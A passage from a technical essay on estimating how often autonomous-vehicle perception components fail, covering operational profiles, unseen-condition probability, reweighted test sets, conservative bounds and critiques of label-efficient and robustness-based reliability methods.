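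Estimating a 1% share to within a tenth of its value would take about 38,000 independent observations. A large fleet can count that many pedestrians in a day, but those observations would not be independent, because the same storm affects every vehicle in the city. If a city has 40 nights of heavy rain a year, a year of data contains only those 40, however many vehicles are on the road. A Dirichlet distribution that treats every pedestrian or mile as an independent observation will greatly understate the uncertainty about the weather.

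A fleet average can also be wrong for each vehicle in the fleet. In an invented example from Popov (2025), *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, the most dangerous condition starts with 10 of 100 prior counts. One car then drives 45 of its next 100 miles in that condition, which raises the condition's estimated share for that car to 55 in 200, or 27.5%.

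### A million conditions

Ten attributes with four levels each give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, operating conditions. A fleet that recorded a million pedestrians would average less than one per condition. Herd and colleagues mention a prior count of 1 for each condition as a typical choice. Those prior counts would add up to more than the number of recorded pedestrians, so the estimated shares would mostly reflect the assumption that every condition is equally common.

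Their experiment had little data for some conditions, even though it used only two attributes, weather and time of day. The test images showed only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. They acknowledge that an ODD with dozens of attributes would leave many conditions with hardly any evidence.

For ten attributes with four levels each, estimating each attribute separately and multiplying the probabilities takes 30 free parameters instead of over a million. Herd and colleagues combine their estimates for rain, wind and time of day this way, which is correct only if the attributes are independent. Suppose 5% of pedestrians appear in heavy rain and 20% appear at night. Multiplying gives 1% for both together. But if 30% of the pedestrians in heavy rain appear at night, perhaps because storms there tend to arrive late, the true share is 1.5%. Multiplying also gives a small positive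 probability to combinations that don't occur, such as snowfall on a hot day.

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) handles some of these dependencies with a tree of features, where overtaking, for example, appears only under roads with several lanes. The tree excludes impossible combinations but does not give frequencies for the rest. A developer can also merge conditions in which the detector performs similarly, but has to test the detector to identify them.

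Adding more conditions to the profile doesn't help if the taxonomy lacks the attribute that matters. Most taxonomies classify a person carrying a large mirror across the road only as a pedestrian. If the detector always misses people with mirrors, the error is averaged into the results for "clear, urban, daytime" and can't be identified from the profile.

### The probability of meeting something new

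A table of observed shares gives every unseen condition a probability of zero. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the probability that belongs to the unseen conditions the *missing mass*. The classic estimate of it comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

probability that the next observation is new ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of conditions that occurred exactly once. If we set aside one observation, its condition does not appear in the rest of the data only if it occurred exactly once. This is true of a fraction f₁/n of the observations, so f₁/n is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will have a new condition.

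Suppose a fleet records 10,000 independent encounters and 150 conditions occur exactly once. The estimated probability that the next encounter falls in an unseen condition is 150/10,000, or 1.5%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds that, for n observations, the expected squared error of this estimate is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the true distribution. The typical error here is therefore at most about 0.8 percentage points.

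A 1.5% share is large for a reliability claim. If there is no evidence of how the detector performs in those conditions, it might fail every time, and a strict assessor might reject any claim of an overall failure probability below 0.015. Even if the detector missed only 1 pedestrian in 100 there, those conditions would add 0.00015 to the overall failure probability, more than the 0.0001 allowed by a claim of 1 in 10,000.

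The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides the conditions. What counts as new ranges from nothing, with two broad conditions, to almost everything, with a million. The estimate also does not account for people with mirrors, because they fall in a condition that the fleet has already seen.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea from conditions with no data to conditions with too little. Their measure is the total probability of conditions with fewer than a chosen number of observations. They tested it on data from wearable motion sensors and on hospital records, not on driving. In both cases, about 95% of the probability lay in conditions with fewer than five observations.

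That figure mostly reflects how finely they divided the data. The hospital set had 275 admissions sorted by diagnosis code, so few codes could have appeared five times. They also computed the results from observed shares, which leaves out conditions that never occurred. The measure is still useful for comparing datasets using the same list of conditions.

*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) examines how common a type of scenario must be for a dataset to contain it. If a type makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, the formula for failure-free demands shows that about 30,000 independent scenarios give a 95% chance of at least one example. If there are 100 such types, about 76,000 scenarios give a 95% chance of seeing them all.

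### Coverage is a different measure

ISO requires comparing the test scenarios with the ODD definition to analyse how much of the ODD they cover. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews many ways to measure coverage, from the branch coverage of ordinary programs to "buckets" of scenario parameters. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) distinguishes whether the recorded driving covers the ODD from whether the scenarios extracted from the recordings cover their contents. It also warns that coverage can be high while relevant aspects are missing. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes a similar check for a learned planner, counting how often each road context appears in its training data.

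Most such measures count conditions, but reliability depends on how often the conditions occur and how the component performs in them. For the dry city, a test set with only clear weather covers one of the two conditions, or 50%. Weighted by use, it covers 99% of pedestrians, but half of all misses happen in the remaining 1%. Coverage is a good way to find gaps in the tests, but neither percentage measures the failure probability.

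### Reweighting a test set

Training and test sets are not operational profiles, since developers often over-represent rare cases on purpose.

BDD100K is not an operational profile either, because a real fleet might meet far more or far less fog than the dataset contains. Herd and colleagues are right to weight the results for each condition by its frequency, but they take both the results and the frequencies from BDD100K. The weighted success rate is therefore the same as the unweighted one, 65.3%, and describes BDD100K rather than a real fleet.

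With shares from the road, the correction is easy. If the detector misses kᵢ of nᵢ pedestrians in condition i, the reweighted estimate is

p̂ = w₁k₁/n₁ + w₂k₂/n₂ + … + wₘkₘ/nₘ

Suppose a test set has 10,000 pedestrians in clear weather and 10,000 in heavy rain at night. The detector from the two-city example would miss about 1 of the first group and 100 of the second. The raw miss rate is again about 0.005, but weighting the two groups by their shares in the dry city gives 0.0002. The raw figure is 25 times too high for that city only because the test set has a different mix of conditions.

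Reweighting has a cost, because some test results count for much more than others. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*,

n_eff = N / (w₁²/t₁ + w₂²/t₂ + … + wₘ²/tₘ)

where N is the total number of tests and tᵢ is the share of tests in condition i. For the even split it gives about 10,200 out of 20,000.

The formula is too pessimistic here because it assumes results vary equally in every condition. Calculating the standard error directly gives about 0.0001 for both the even split and a random sample of 20,000 from the dry city. The even split wastes tests in one sense, but it provides far more data on the condition that produces half the misses.

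Having too few tests in a difficult condition is a much bigger problem. Suppose only 20 of the 20,000 pedestrians appear in heavy rain at night, and the developer wants to launch in the wet city, where that condition has a 10% share. The effective sample size drops to about 1,850. The detector also has an 82% chance of missing none of the 20. If that happens, the reweighted miss rate would be about 0.00009, one-twelfth of the true rate, because the test recorded no misses in that condition to reweight.

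### A bound for a different profile

A cautious assessor needs an upper bound on failure probability that remains valid when the test and operational profiles differ. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) gives one for nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor in response to several classes of emergency. The bound assumes that the system has passed every test.

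Let qᵢ be the unknown failure probability in condition i. The chance of no failures in nᵢ tests of each condition is at most exp(−(q₁n₁ + … + qₘnₘ)). The confidence level C rules out any combination of failure probabilities for which this chance is below 1 − C. What remains must satisfy

q₁n₁ + … + qₘnₘ ≤ ln(1 / (1 − C))

The assessor then looks for the worst overall failure probability, w₁q₁ + … + wₘqₘ, that this limit allows. The worst case puts all the failures in the condition with the fewest tests relative to its use, so the bound is

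p ≤ max(wᵢ/nᵢ) · ln(1 / (1 − C))

At 95% confidence, the logarithm is about 3. If the test profile matches real use, wᵢ/nᵢ equals 1/N for every i, and the bound is the familiar 3/N.

Suppose an improved detector passes 30,000 tests in the dry city's proportions, with 29,700 pedestrians in clear weather and 300 in heavy rain at night. Its bound for the dry city is 1 in 10,000. In the wet city, the share of heavy rain at night is ten times larger, so the bound is 1 in 1,000. Bishop and Povyakalo interpret this as a loss of relevant tests, with only 3,000 of the 30,000 still counting because the rest are surplus clear-weather tests. Uncertainty about the share also raises the bound. If heavy rain at night might make up 3.6% of demands in the dry city, the bound there is 3.6 in 10,000.

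An even split works well here. With 15,000 tests in each condition, the bound is about 2 in 10,000 for the dry city and slightly less for the wet one, and it cannot exceed 2 in 10,000 for any mix of the two. A balanced test set therefore gives a robust bound, although its miss rate is misleading unless it is reweighted. The advantage shrinks as the number of conditions grows, because in the worst case an even split loosens the bound by a factor equal to that number.

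The original paper gives an example with 3,000 tests in five classes, one of which had only six tests. If that class were ten percentage points more common than expected, the bound would rise 51-fold under the simple formula and about 40-fold under an exact calculation. Another 300 tests of that class would limit the increase from a ten-point error in any class to a factor of about 2.3. With 300 more tests in every class, the original bound would hold for any error of up to ten points.

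This precaution takes little effort for a system with five classes of demand. The method suits learned detectors less well because they usually fail some tests. An assessor would then have to bound the miss rate separately in each condition and weight the bounds, which takes more data. The method also assumes that qᵢ is the same in testing and on the road, so heavy rain at night in the test must be equivalent to heavy rain at night on the road.

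### What operators have measured

Public data on real fleets are much coarser than these calculations need. The best-documented fleet belongs to Waymo, an American robotaxi company. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025, split by city:

| City | Share of miles | Million miles |
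|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 40.2% | 68.6 |
| San Francisco | 31.4% | 53.6 |
| Los Angeles | 22.2% | 37.9 |
| Austin | 6.3% | 10.8 |

To match miles with crash reports, the paper applies these shares to an estimated 116 million miles. This assumes that the mix of cities was the same in the period the crash reports cover as over the fleet's whole history, which is doubtful for a growing service. The total could also plausibly be anywhere from 100 to 130 million miles, which gives crash rates from 6.3 down to 4.8 per million miles.

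The city shares measure exposure, but they don't show how much of the driving took place at night or in rain. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adds up California's figures across companies and gets 23.4 million autonomous miles from December 2020 to November 2024. The figures are monthly totals, so they can show seasonal changes in mileage but not the weather in which the cars drove.

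Crash reports cannot supply an operational profile. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that the US reports are not adjusted for miles driven or for the distribution of conditions. If most reported crashes happen at junctions, that may be because junctions are dangerous or because robotaxis spend much of their time there. Popov searched American, British and German accident records for a suitable field dataset and found none with enough detail.

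Operators presumably have this information, since their vehicles record where and when they drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cites the RAVE checklist, under which researchers studying automated driving crashes should account for geography, road type, operating conditions and ODD. Outsiders can only do this if companies publish miles by condition. Even a table of each city's miles by rain, darkness and road type would be a large improvement.

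### A new city or a new season

When a service expands to a new city, the developer can treat the city as a new condition or as a new mix of old ones. Treating it as a new condition discards all earlier evidence, and without tests there, the failure probability could be anything up to 1. Treating it as a new mix lets the developer reuse that evidence, which is the main practical reason to build a profile from weather and road types instead of place names. Popov suggests estimating the new region's profile from human driving there and combining it with the fleet's measured failure rates in each condition. He warns that data from a mild climate will be of little use near the polar circle.

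This reuse assumes that a condition is the same everywhere, but the new city may have different street lighting, road markings, vehicles and clothing. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) more cautiously treat a move to another country as a change in the failure rate itself, and use whatever the assessor can justify about how the old and new rates are related.

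Seasons can invalidate a profile even if the operator changes nothing. Suppose a vehicle encounters 0.2% of its pedestrians in heavy rain at night in the summer half of the year and 1.8% in the winter half, with equal numbers of pedestrians in each. The yearly average is 1%, as in the dry city, but the detector from the two-city example misses more than twice as many pedestrians in winter as in summer. If an improved detector passed 30,000 tests in summer proportions, its bound of 1 in 10,000 would rise to 9 in 10,000 in winter, which would cover the first six months of a service launched in October.

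Snow is harder, because a developer from a warm region may have no tests in it. If 2% of pedestrians in the new city appear in snow, the bound on the overall failure probability cannot be lower than 2% without snow tests. 600 snow tests without a miss are enough to restore a bound of 1 in 10,000, provided the other conditions have enough tests for their new shares. But those 600 tests support a bound of only 1 in 200 for snow itself, so the fleet could meet its overall target while missing one in every 200 pedestrians in snow.

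## Estimating how often a learned perception component fails

An operational profile gives the weight of each condition in the failure-probability sum, but the failure probability in each condition has to come from tests. A fleet can record millions of images, but someone has to label them before anyone can tell which ones the detector got wrong. Researchers have tried to learn more from each label by carefully selecting which images to label, keeping separate counts for each operating condition, or testing altered copies of images that are already labelled. In the published experiments, none of these approaches comes close to supporting a claim such as 1 miss in 10,000.

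### Choosing which images to label

The tester starts with a trained model, a large set of unlabelled images from real use, and enough money to label a small part of the set. The simplest approach is to draw n images at random, label them and count the model's errors. If the true error rate is p, the estimate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so halving its standard error takes four times as many labels.

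Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, use the model's own outputs to choose the images. Their simpler method sorts images by confidence, the score that a classifier attaches to its answer. The most confident 80% form one group, the next 10% a second and the remaining 10% a third. The tester spends 20% of the labels on the large group and 40% on each small one, then weights the error rates e₁, e₂ and e₃ by group size:

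p̂ = 0.8e₁ + 0.1e₂ + 0.1e₃

The weights undo the uneven sampling, so the estimate is *unbiased*, which means that it is right on average over many repetitions.

Suppose the model gets 0.1% of the images it is most confident about wrong, 2% of the middle group and 30% of the least confident group, or 3.3% overall. With 500 labels, the variance of the estimated error rate is 28% of what a random sample of 500 would give. Random sampling would need about 1,800 labels to be equally precise. Li and colleagues found similar reductions on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where the variance was 20% to 38% of what random sampling gave.

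The method failed on a network trained with wrong labels, for example with the 8s and 0s swapped. The network misread about a fifth of the digits, and the variance was 2.9 to 3.8 times higher than with random sampling. How the method allocates its labels explains most of this increase. If confidence is unrelated to errors, the allocation changes the variance by a factor of 0.8²/0.2 + 0.1²/0.4 + 0.1²/0.4 = 3.25. A developer who takes a detector to a new city runs the same risk, because confidence scores are least trustworthy where the model performs poorly, and the test is meant to find out whether it does.

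Their main method selects images using the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, which are a kind of summary of the image, rather than the network's confidence. It picks a sample in which each neuron's outputs have much the same distribution as in the full set. The algorithm starts with 30 random images and adds five at a time, each time choosing from 300 random groups the one that brings the sample closest to the full set. In 20 experiments, the variance of the estimates was 38% to 71% of the variance under random sampling, so about half as many labels gave the same precision. These experiments included two networks that predict steering angles from road images, some of which had altered lighting or small rectangles blocking part of the view.

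The reduction in labels was smallest, at about 30%, for a network that read 98.7% of the digits correctly. Safety claims concern far more accurate components. With random sampling, estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with a typical error of 20% takes about 250,000 labels. Even if the 30% reduction still held at that level, about 175,000 would still be needed.

### Looking for errors without biasing the estimate

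When a model is accurate, a random sample of images contains few errors for engineers to learn from. If a model gets 0.95% of images wrong, 50 random images contain no error at all 62% of the time. To find more errors, *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method that searches for them deliberately. DeepEST needs a score for how likely the model is to get each image wrong, which can be based on the model's confidence, the image's distance from the training images, or both.

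1. The tester draws the first image at random and labels it.
2. For each later image, the method favours suspicious images with probability 0.8 and draws at random with probability 0.2.
3. It records q, the probability with which it chose that particular image.
4. The tester labels the image, and the method turns the result into an estimate of the overall error rate.

The estimate from one step is

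z = (errors found so far + y/q) / N

where N is the number of images in the full set, and y is 1 if the model got the new image wrong and 0 otherwise. An image with ten times the chance of selection counts a tenth as much, so y/q equals, on average, the number of errors among the images that have no label yet. Adding the errors already found gives the total. The final estimate is the average over all steps.

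Guerriero and colleagues compared this method with random sampling on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using 200 labels per test and 30 repetitions. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, respectively. The last two columns give precision relative to random sampling; a value of 2 means half the variance.

| Network and dataset | True error rate | Errors found: random | Errors found: confidence | Errors found: combined | Precision: confidence | Precision: combined |
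|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN5, MNIST | 0.95% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| LeNet5, MNIST | 1.32% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| CN12, CIFAR-10 | 19.3% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 29.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The confidence score found the most errors in every case, but its estimates were always less precise than those from random sampling. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, random sampling would have matched its precision with about a seventh of the labels. The combined score did much better on the accurate MNIST networks, where a precision ratio of 7.9 means random sampling would need nearly eight times as many labels to match it. Its two ratios below 1 could be due to chance, since 30 repetitions leave such ratios uncertain by about a factor of two.

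The method is weak when the model makes an error on an image that looks unsuspicious. Such an image may be selected only through the random draw, with a probability of about 0.2/N. If it is drawn, y/q is about 5N, which raises that step's estimate by 5 and the average over 200 steps by 0.025. A model with a true error rate of 1% could then appear to have an error rate of 3.5%. Most repetitions of the test never draw such an image and underestimate the error rate. The estimate is still right on average across repetitions, but a developer runs the test only once and may get a result that is too low or much too high.

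Guerriero and colleagues also tested the hidden-layer method from Li and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, its estimates drifted from the true accuracy at 200 labels and above. The method does not record each image's chance of selection, so it has no equivalent of q for correcting an unrepresentative sample.

These methods are better suited to estimating a moderate error rate than to proving a very low one. Suppose the developer uses the three confidence groups and finds no errors. The conservative bound for mismatched test and operational profiles then depends on the group with the fewest labels relative to its use, which here is the confident 80%. That bound is 12/n, compared with 3/n for a random sample, so supporting a claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 120,000 error-free labels instead of 30,000.

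A digit classifier gives a confidence for every image, but a pedestrian detector, which these experiments did not test, may give no score for a pedestrian it overlooks. The tester would then have to rank whole images by some other sign of a possible error, such as an object that appears in one frame and vanishes in the next.

### When the labels are wrong

All of these estimates treat the label as the truth. If a share e of labels is wrong and the mistakes have nothing to do with the model's errors, the measured error rate is

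p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If a model's true error rate is 1 in 10,000 and 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, the measured error rate is 11 in 10,000, almost all of it due to the wrong labels. This is fairly easy to fix, because the model and the labels would disagree on only about 33 of 30,000 images, and experts could recheck them all.

Rechecking disagreements between the annotator and the detector does not reveal pedestrians that both missed. If annotators overlook half of the pedestrians that the detector misses, a detector that misses 2 in 10,000 pedestrians appears to miss 1 in 10,000. The developer needs a source of labels that fails for different reasons than the detector, such as a lidar recording of the same scene or an annotator who also sees frames from a few seconds later, when the pedestrian is closer.

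Sampling images at unequal rates makes individual label errors more damaging. In the three-group method, one wrong label in the confident group changes the estimate 16 times as much as one in a small group. In DeepEST, one wrong label on an unsuspicious image can add 2.5 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, as much as a real error. Both methods therefore need especially careful labels for the images that look easiest.

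### Separate counts for each condition

CUBICS, the framework from Herd and colleagues, takes a list of operating conditions, an estimate of how often each occurs, and separate counts of the detector's hits and misses under each condition. The counts can come from a test set or from *shadow mode*, in which a component processes real traffic without controlling the vehicle.

CUBICS turns r hits and s misses into an *opinion*, which has three parts that add up to 1:

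- belief, b = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief, d = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty, u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The expected recall, or share of people found, is b + a·u, where a is the recall the assessor assumes before seeing any data. Together, b, u and a are another way to write a beta distribution, the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet distribution used for shares of use. The notation comes from subjective logic, a calculus for combining uncertain evidence.

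Herd and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated component whose failure rates they had chosen. After 5,000 simulated cycles in eight conditions, the estimates had converged towards the true rates, though they remained more uncertain in the rare conditions. This confirms that the calculation works when its assumptions hold and the component's condition is always known.

The detector that they tested on BDD100K was YOLOv12, which they had trained on 70,000 other images from the same collection. With a set to 0.5, its results for people give these opinions:

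| Condition | Hits | Misses | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

For fog at dawn or dusk, the 95% range of the beta distribution runs from about 10% to 44%. The detector is almost certainly worse there than in clear daylight, but 22 people are too few to estimate how much worse. An assessor whose prior assumes a recall of 10% gets an expected recall of 21.7%, and one whose prior assumes 90% gets 28.3%. In clear daylight, the same difference in priors changes the expected recall by only 0.04 percentage points.

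The condition a vehicle is driving in is not always certain, so CUBICS divides each result among the possible conditions. If there is an 80% chance that it is raining, a miss adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

Dividing evidence by a weather classifier's probabilities can let common conditions outweigh a rare one, just as wrong weather labels can. If the classifier gave fog at dawn or dusk a probability of only 0.5% for each of the 4,242 people in clear daylight, the expected recall in fog would wrongly rise to 44% while the uncertainty fell from 0.083 to 0.044. Herd and colleagues write that uncertainty increases as more evidence goes to the wrong condition, but their formula implies that it decreases for the condition that receives the evidence.

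### What the extra uncertainty means

CUBICS finally combines the conditions into one overall opinion, weighting each by how often it occurs. The expected recall is 0.653, the same as in the pooled count, but the uncertainty is about 21 times as large (0.00174 instead of 0.000081). For bicycles, cars and trucks, the ratio is between 15 and 25.

The combined opinion's u is equivalent to a sample of about 1,150 people instead of 24,650. The 95% range for recall widens from about ±0.6 percentage points to about ±2.8, so a 21-fold increase in u makes the range less than five times as wide.

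Herd and colleagues argue that the pooled figure can be overconfident because it assumes constant operating conditions, but this is incorrect for the mix of conditions in the test set. If the people were a random and independent sample from that mix, each would have the same overall chance of detection before the weather is known, and the ordinary pooled range would be right however much the conditions differed. The separate counts are useful when the mix changes. If 10% of a fleet's pedestrians appeared in fog at dawn or dusk and recall elsewhere stayed at 0.653, overall recall would fall to about 0.61, a drop that can't be calculated from the pooled count alone.

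The pooled range is probably too narrow for another reason, which also affects CUBICS. People in the same image share the same light, the same camera and often the same obstruction. With m people per image and a correlation of ρ between their results, n people are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If the 22 people in fog came from five images and the correlation were 0.5, they would be worth about eight. Herd and colleagues do not give the number of images behind these 22 people, and the method treats each person as a separate trial. They do acknowledge that failures may cluster in circumstances that their conditions don't separate, such as dark clothing at night. Counting images or scenes instead of people would be a simple improvement.

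BDD100K's mix of conditions does not match any fleet's operational profile. Even if the recall figure were weighted by a real fleet's shares of use, it would not measure how often a vehicle notices a pedestrian too late, because it counts every labelled person equally, whether nearby and fully visible or distant and almost hidden. As with the stop signs, single images also cannot show whether the detector keeps missing the same few people.

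The prior also makes high reliability harder to claim. With a set to 0.5, a condition in which the detector has found n people without a miss has an expected miss rate of 1/(n + 2). That rate falls to 1 in 10,000 only after 9,998 people. Reaching it in each of 27 conditions would require detecting about 270,000 people without a miss, and the result would still be an expected value, which is weaker than a confidence bound. An assessor could start from a more optimistic prior, but would need evidence for it.

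### Combining the profile with robustness

Dong and colleagues try to learn more from each labelled image by also testing slightly altered copies of it. If the alterations are too small to change the correct label, one label is enough for thousands of copies. Their model, which extends a 2021 version by Zhao and colleagues, estimates λ, the probability that a classifier misclassifies the next input. It needs a trained classifier, labelled data, and data that represent the operational profile.

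The method starts by dividing all possible inputs into cells, which must be small enough that every input in a cell has the same correct label. To choose the size, the assessor finds the closest pair of examples with different labels and makes the cells smaller than the distance between them.

The next step estimates Opᵢ, the probability that an input falls in cell i, by *kernel density estimation*. This technique places a small bump over each recorded input and adds up the bumps. In one dimension, with n recorded inputs Xⱼ, the density at x is

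Ôp(x) = (1/nh) · Σ K((x − Xⱼ)/h)

K is the shape of the bump and h is its width. Multiplying the density at the centre of a cell by the cell's volume gives Opᵢ. The assessor repeats the estimate on random resamples of the data to see how uncertain Opᵢ is.

The assessor then draws random inputs from each cell and counts the share λᵢ that the classifier gets wrong. Finally, the model adds up the cells:

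E[λ] = Σ E[λᵢ] · E[Opᵢ]

V[λ] = Σ ( E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Opᵢ] )

upper bound = E[λ] + z · √V[λ]

E is the estimate, V is its variance, and z is 1.96 for a 97.5% bound. The first formula is the usual weighted sum, but over tiny cells instead of operating conditions.

Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions. Each is harder to justify for road images than for simple data:

| Assumption | Possible problem on the road |
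|---|---|
| Inputs with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the data reveal that distance | At night, an image with a pedestrian in dark clothes can be almost identical to one without |
| The dataset represents the operational profile | Developers often collect extra examples of rare cases |
| All inputs in a small enough cell share one correct label | A new example may show that the cells were too large |
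| In every cell, the classifier does better than random guessing | It may be wrong about a whole group of similar inputs |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Real changes in light, rain and blur follow patterns |
| The estimates for all cells are independent | One weakness can affect many cells at once |
| For images, the choice of which cells to test is the only important source of uncertainty | The estimated profile may itself be far off |

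### The two-dimensional example

Their main example comes from a challenge set by the rail company Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a unit square, and the classifier has to assign it to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The closest points of different classes are 0.004013 apart, so the cells have sides of 0.004, giving 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.

The estimated error probability is 0.00489, compared with 0.00298 for a plain average over all cells, which ignores the profile. The estimate is higher because the profile gives more weight to cells near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are most common and the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

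The published 97.5% upper bound is 0.00490, barely above the estimate. It equals the estimate plus 1.96 times 0.000004, the value in the variance column. The formula uses the square root of the variance, which would give a bound of about 0.0088. The published bound is right only if the column contains standard deviations rather than variances.

Even 0.0088 may be too low because of the independence assumption. The bumps in the density estimate have a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so an error in the profile raises or lowers the probabilities of many neighbouring cells together. The combined typical error of 1,000 equal contributions to the sum is about 32 times that of one cell if their errors are independent, but 1,000 times if the errors all go in the same direction.

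The classifier's test error is 0.018, nearly four times the model's estimate of λ. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's robustness, since it rarely changes its answer within a cell. But λ is the share of random operational inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If the test points come from the operational profile, as the model assumes of its data, the test error is an unbiased estimate of λ however robust the classifier is. The model's estimate is therefore too low, unless the test set was very small or came from a different distribution.

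The treatment of empty cells is a likely cause. A cell that contains no labelled point has no known correct answer, so the model uses the classifier's most common prediction for random points in the cell as the correct label. If the classifier gets the entire cell wrong, every prediction matches the wrong label and the model records no errors.

Suppose the classifier's class boundary is 0.02 too far to the right. The classifier gets a strip of 5 × 250 cells wrong, which is 2% of the square and, if inputs are evenly spread, 2% of all inputs. If those cells are empty, the method finds almost no errors in them, because the classifier is consistent everywhere except at its own misplaced boundary. The vote assigns an error rate of 0% to an empty cell that the classifier gets completely wrong, and with two classes it cannot assign any empty cell a rate above 50%.

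Dong and colleagues recognise that this requires a strong assumption. They suggest finding regions where the classifier performs very badly or paying people to label more inputs there. For a safety claim, a cautious assessor could reflect the lack of evidence by setting the error rate of every empty cell to 1, as the model already does for cells that contain examples of both classes. The estimate would then be high until the developer had collected enough data.

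The labelled cells may also make the classifier look more reliable than it is. Dong and colleagues mention the training set as a possible source of data, and a classifier tends to perform best near the points it was trained on. This classifier's error rate on its training data is only 0.0005.

### From points to images

The same grid cannot work for images because they have too many dimensions. With 250 divisions per dimension, going from two dimensions to eight would already produce about 15 billion billion cells, and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 dimensions.

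Dong and colleagues therefore use a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. They compress MNIST digits to 8 numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs to 16, and estimate the profile in this compressed space. They then turn compressed points back into images and test the classifier on many slightly altered copies of each. A random selection of k images gives

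E[λ] = Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the estimated profile probability of image i. The variance comes from how much the λᵢ differ from one another.

Density estimation is still difficult in 8 or 16 dimensions, because hardly any data points are close together. If points are evenly spread in a two-dimensional square, a smaller square with a tenth of its side length contains 1% of them. To contain 1% of the points in eight dimensions, a cube needs sides 56% as long as the full range, and in 16 dimensions 75%. An estimate of how common an image is therefore depends on images that may look quite different.

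Compression can also remove important details. In the underwater example, the reconstructed images keep the main object but blur the background. A distant pedestrian occupies few pixels and could easily disappear with the background, so images with and without the pedestrian would be compressed to nearly the same point.

As written, the formula for images also appears to count the profile twice. The images come from a dataset that should already represent real use, so a random selection contains common images more often, and weighting them by their probability favours them again. Suppose two regions of equal size contain 90% and 10% of all images, with error rates of 1% and 20%. The true error rate is 2.9%. A random selection draws from the two regions in a ratio of 9 to 1, and the weights multiply this by another 9 to 1, so the rare region gets only 1/82 of the total weight and the estimate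 falls to about 1.2%. A plain average over the selected images would have been correct.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this by testing the most probable cells first, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. They suggest continuing until the tested cells cover, for example, 99% of the profile, then assuming an error rate of 1 for everything else. This is appropriately cautious, but it adds 0.01 to the estimate. To support a claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000, the tested cells would have to cover more than 99.99% of real use, and the assessor would need good reason to trust such a precise coverage figure.

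### What robustness adds to the evidence

On images, the estimates were above the test error instead of below it. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.037 for MNIST, where the test error was 0.024, and 0.234 for CIFAR-10, where it was 0.085. The image networks were much more sensitive to small changes than the two-dimensional classifier. Zhao and colleagues published no confidence bound for either estimate.

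These higher figures may not be more realistic. The altered copies contain random changes to the pixels, and the method treats every change within the permitted range as equally likely. Images from a camera on the road contain glare, motion blur and raindrops, but seldom independent noise of that size in every pixel. If a classifier fails mainly on the artificial noise, the method overestimates how often the classifier will fail in use.

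This can affect which model a developer chooses. Dong and colleagues also trained networks on deliberately altered images to make them more robust. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated failure probability, so a developer who relied on the estimate alone would choose the network that gets nearly twice as many normal photographs wrong. In their test with a ground robot, similar training lowered a sign detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the estimate correctly indicated that reliability could fall.

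Both papers summarise the idea as reliability = generalisability × robustness. The formula is a useful reminder that a model has to handle both new images and small changes to familiar ones, but it doesn't work as a calculation, because a random sample from the road already includes ordinary noise and changes in light. Multiplying the detector's success rate on that sample by a separate robustness score would count the same errors twice.

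Altered copies of an image also do not count as separate demands. A thousand versions of one photograph show how the detector responds to changes around one pedestrian, but not how it responds to a different pedestrian. Robustness tests are most useful when the changes are realistic and their frequency is known. For example, if fleet records show how often haze reaches a given density, a test on hazy copies of real images can help estimate the miss rate in haze before the developer has enough real examples.

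### How far the tests are from the road

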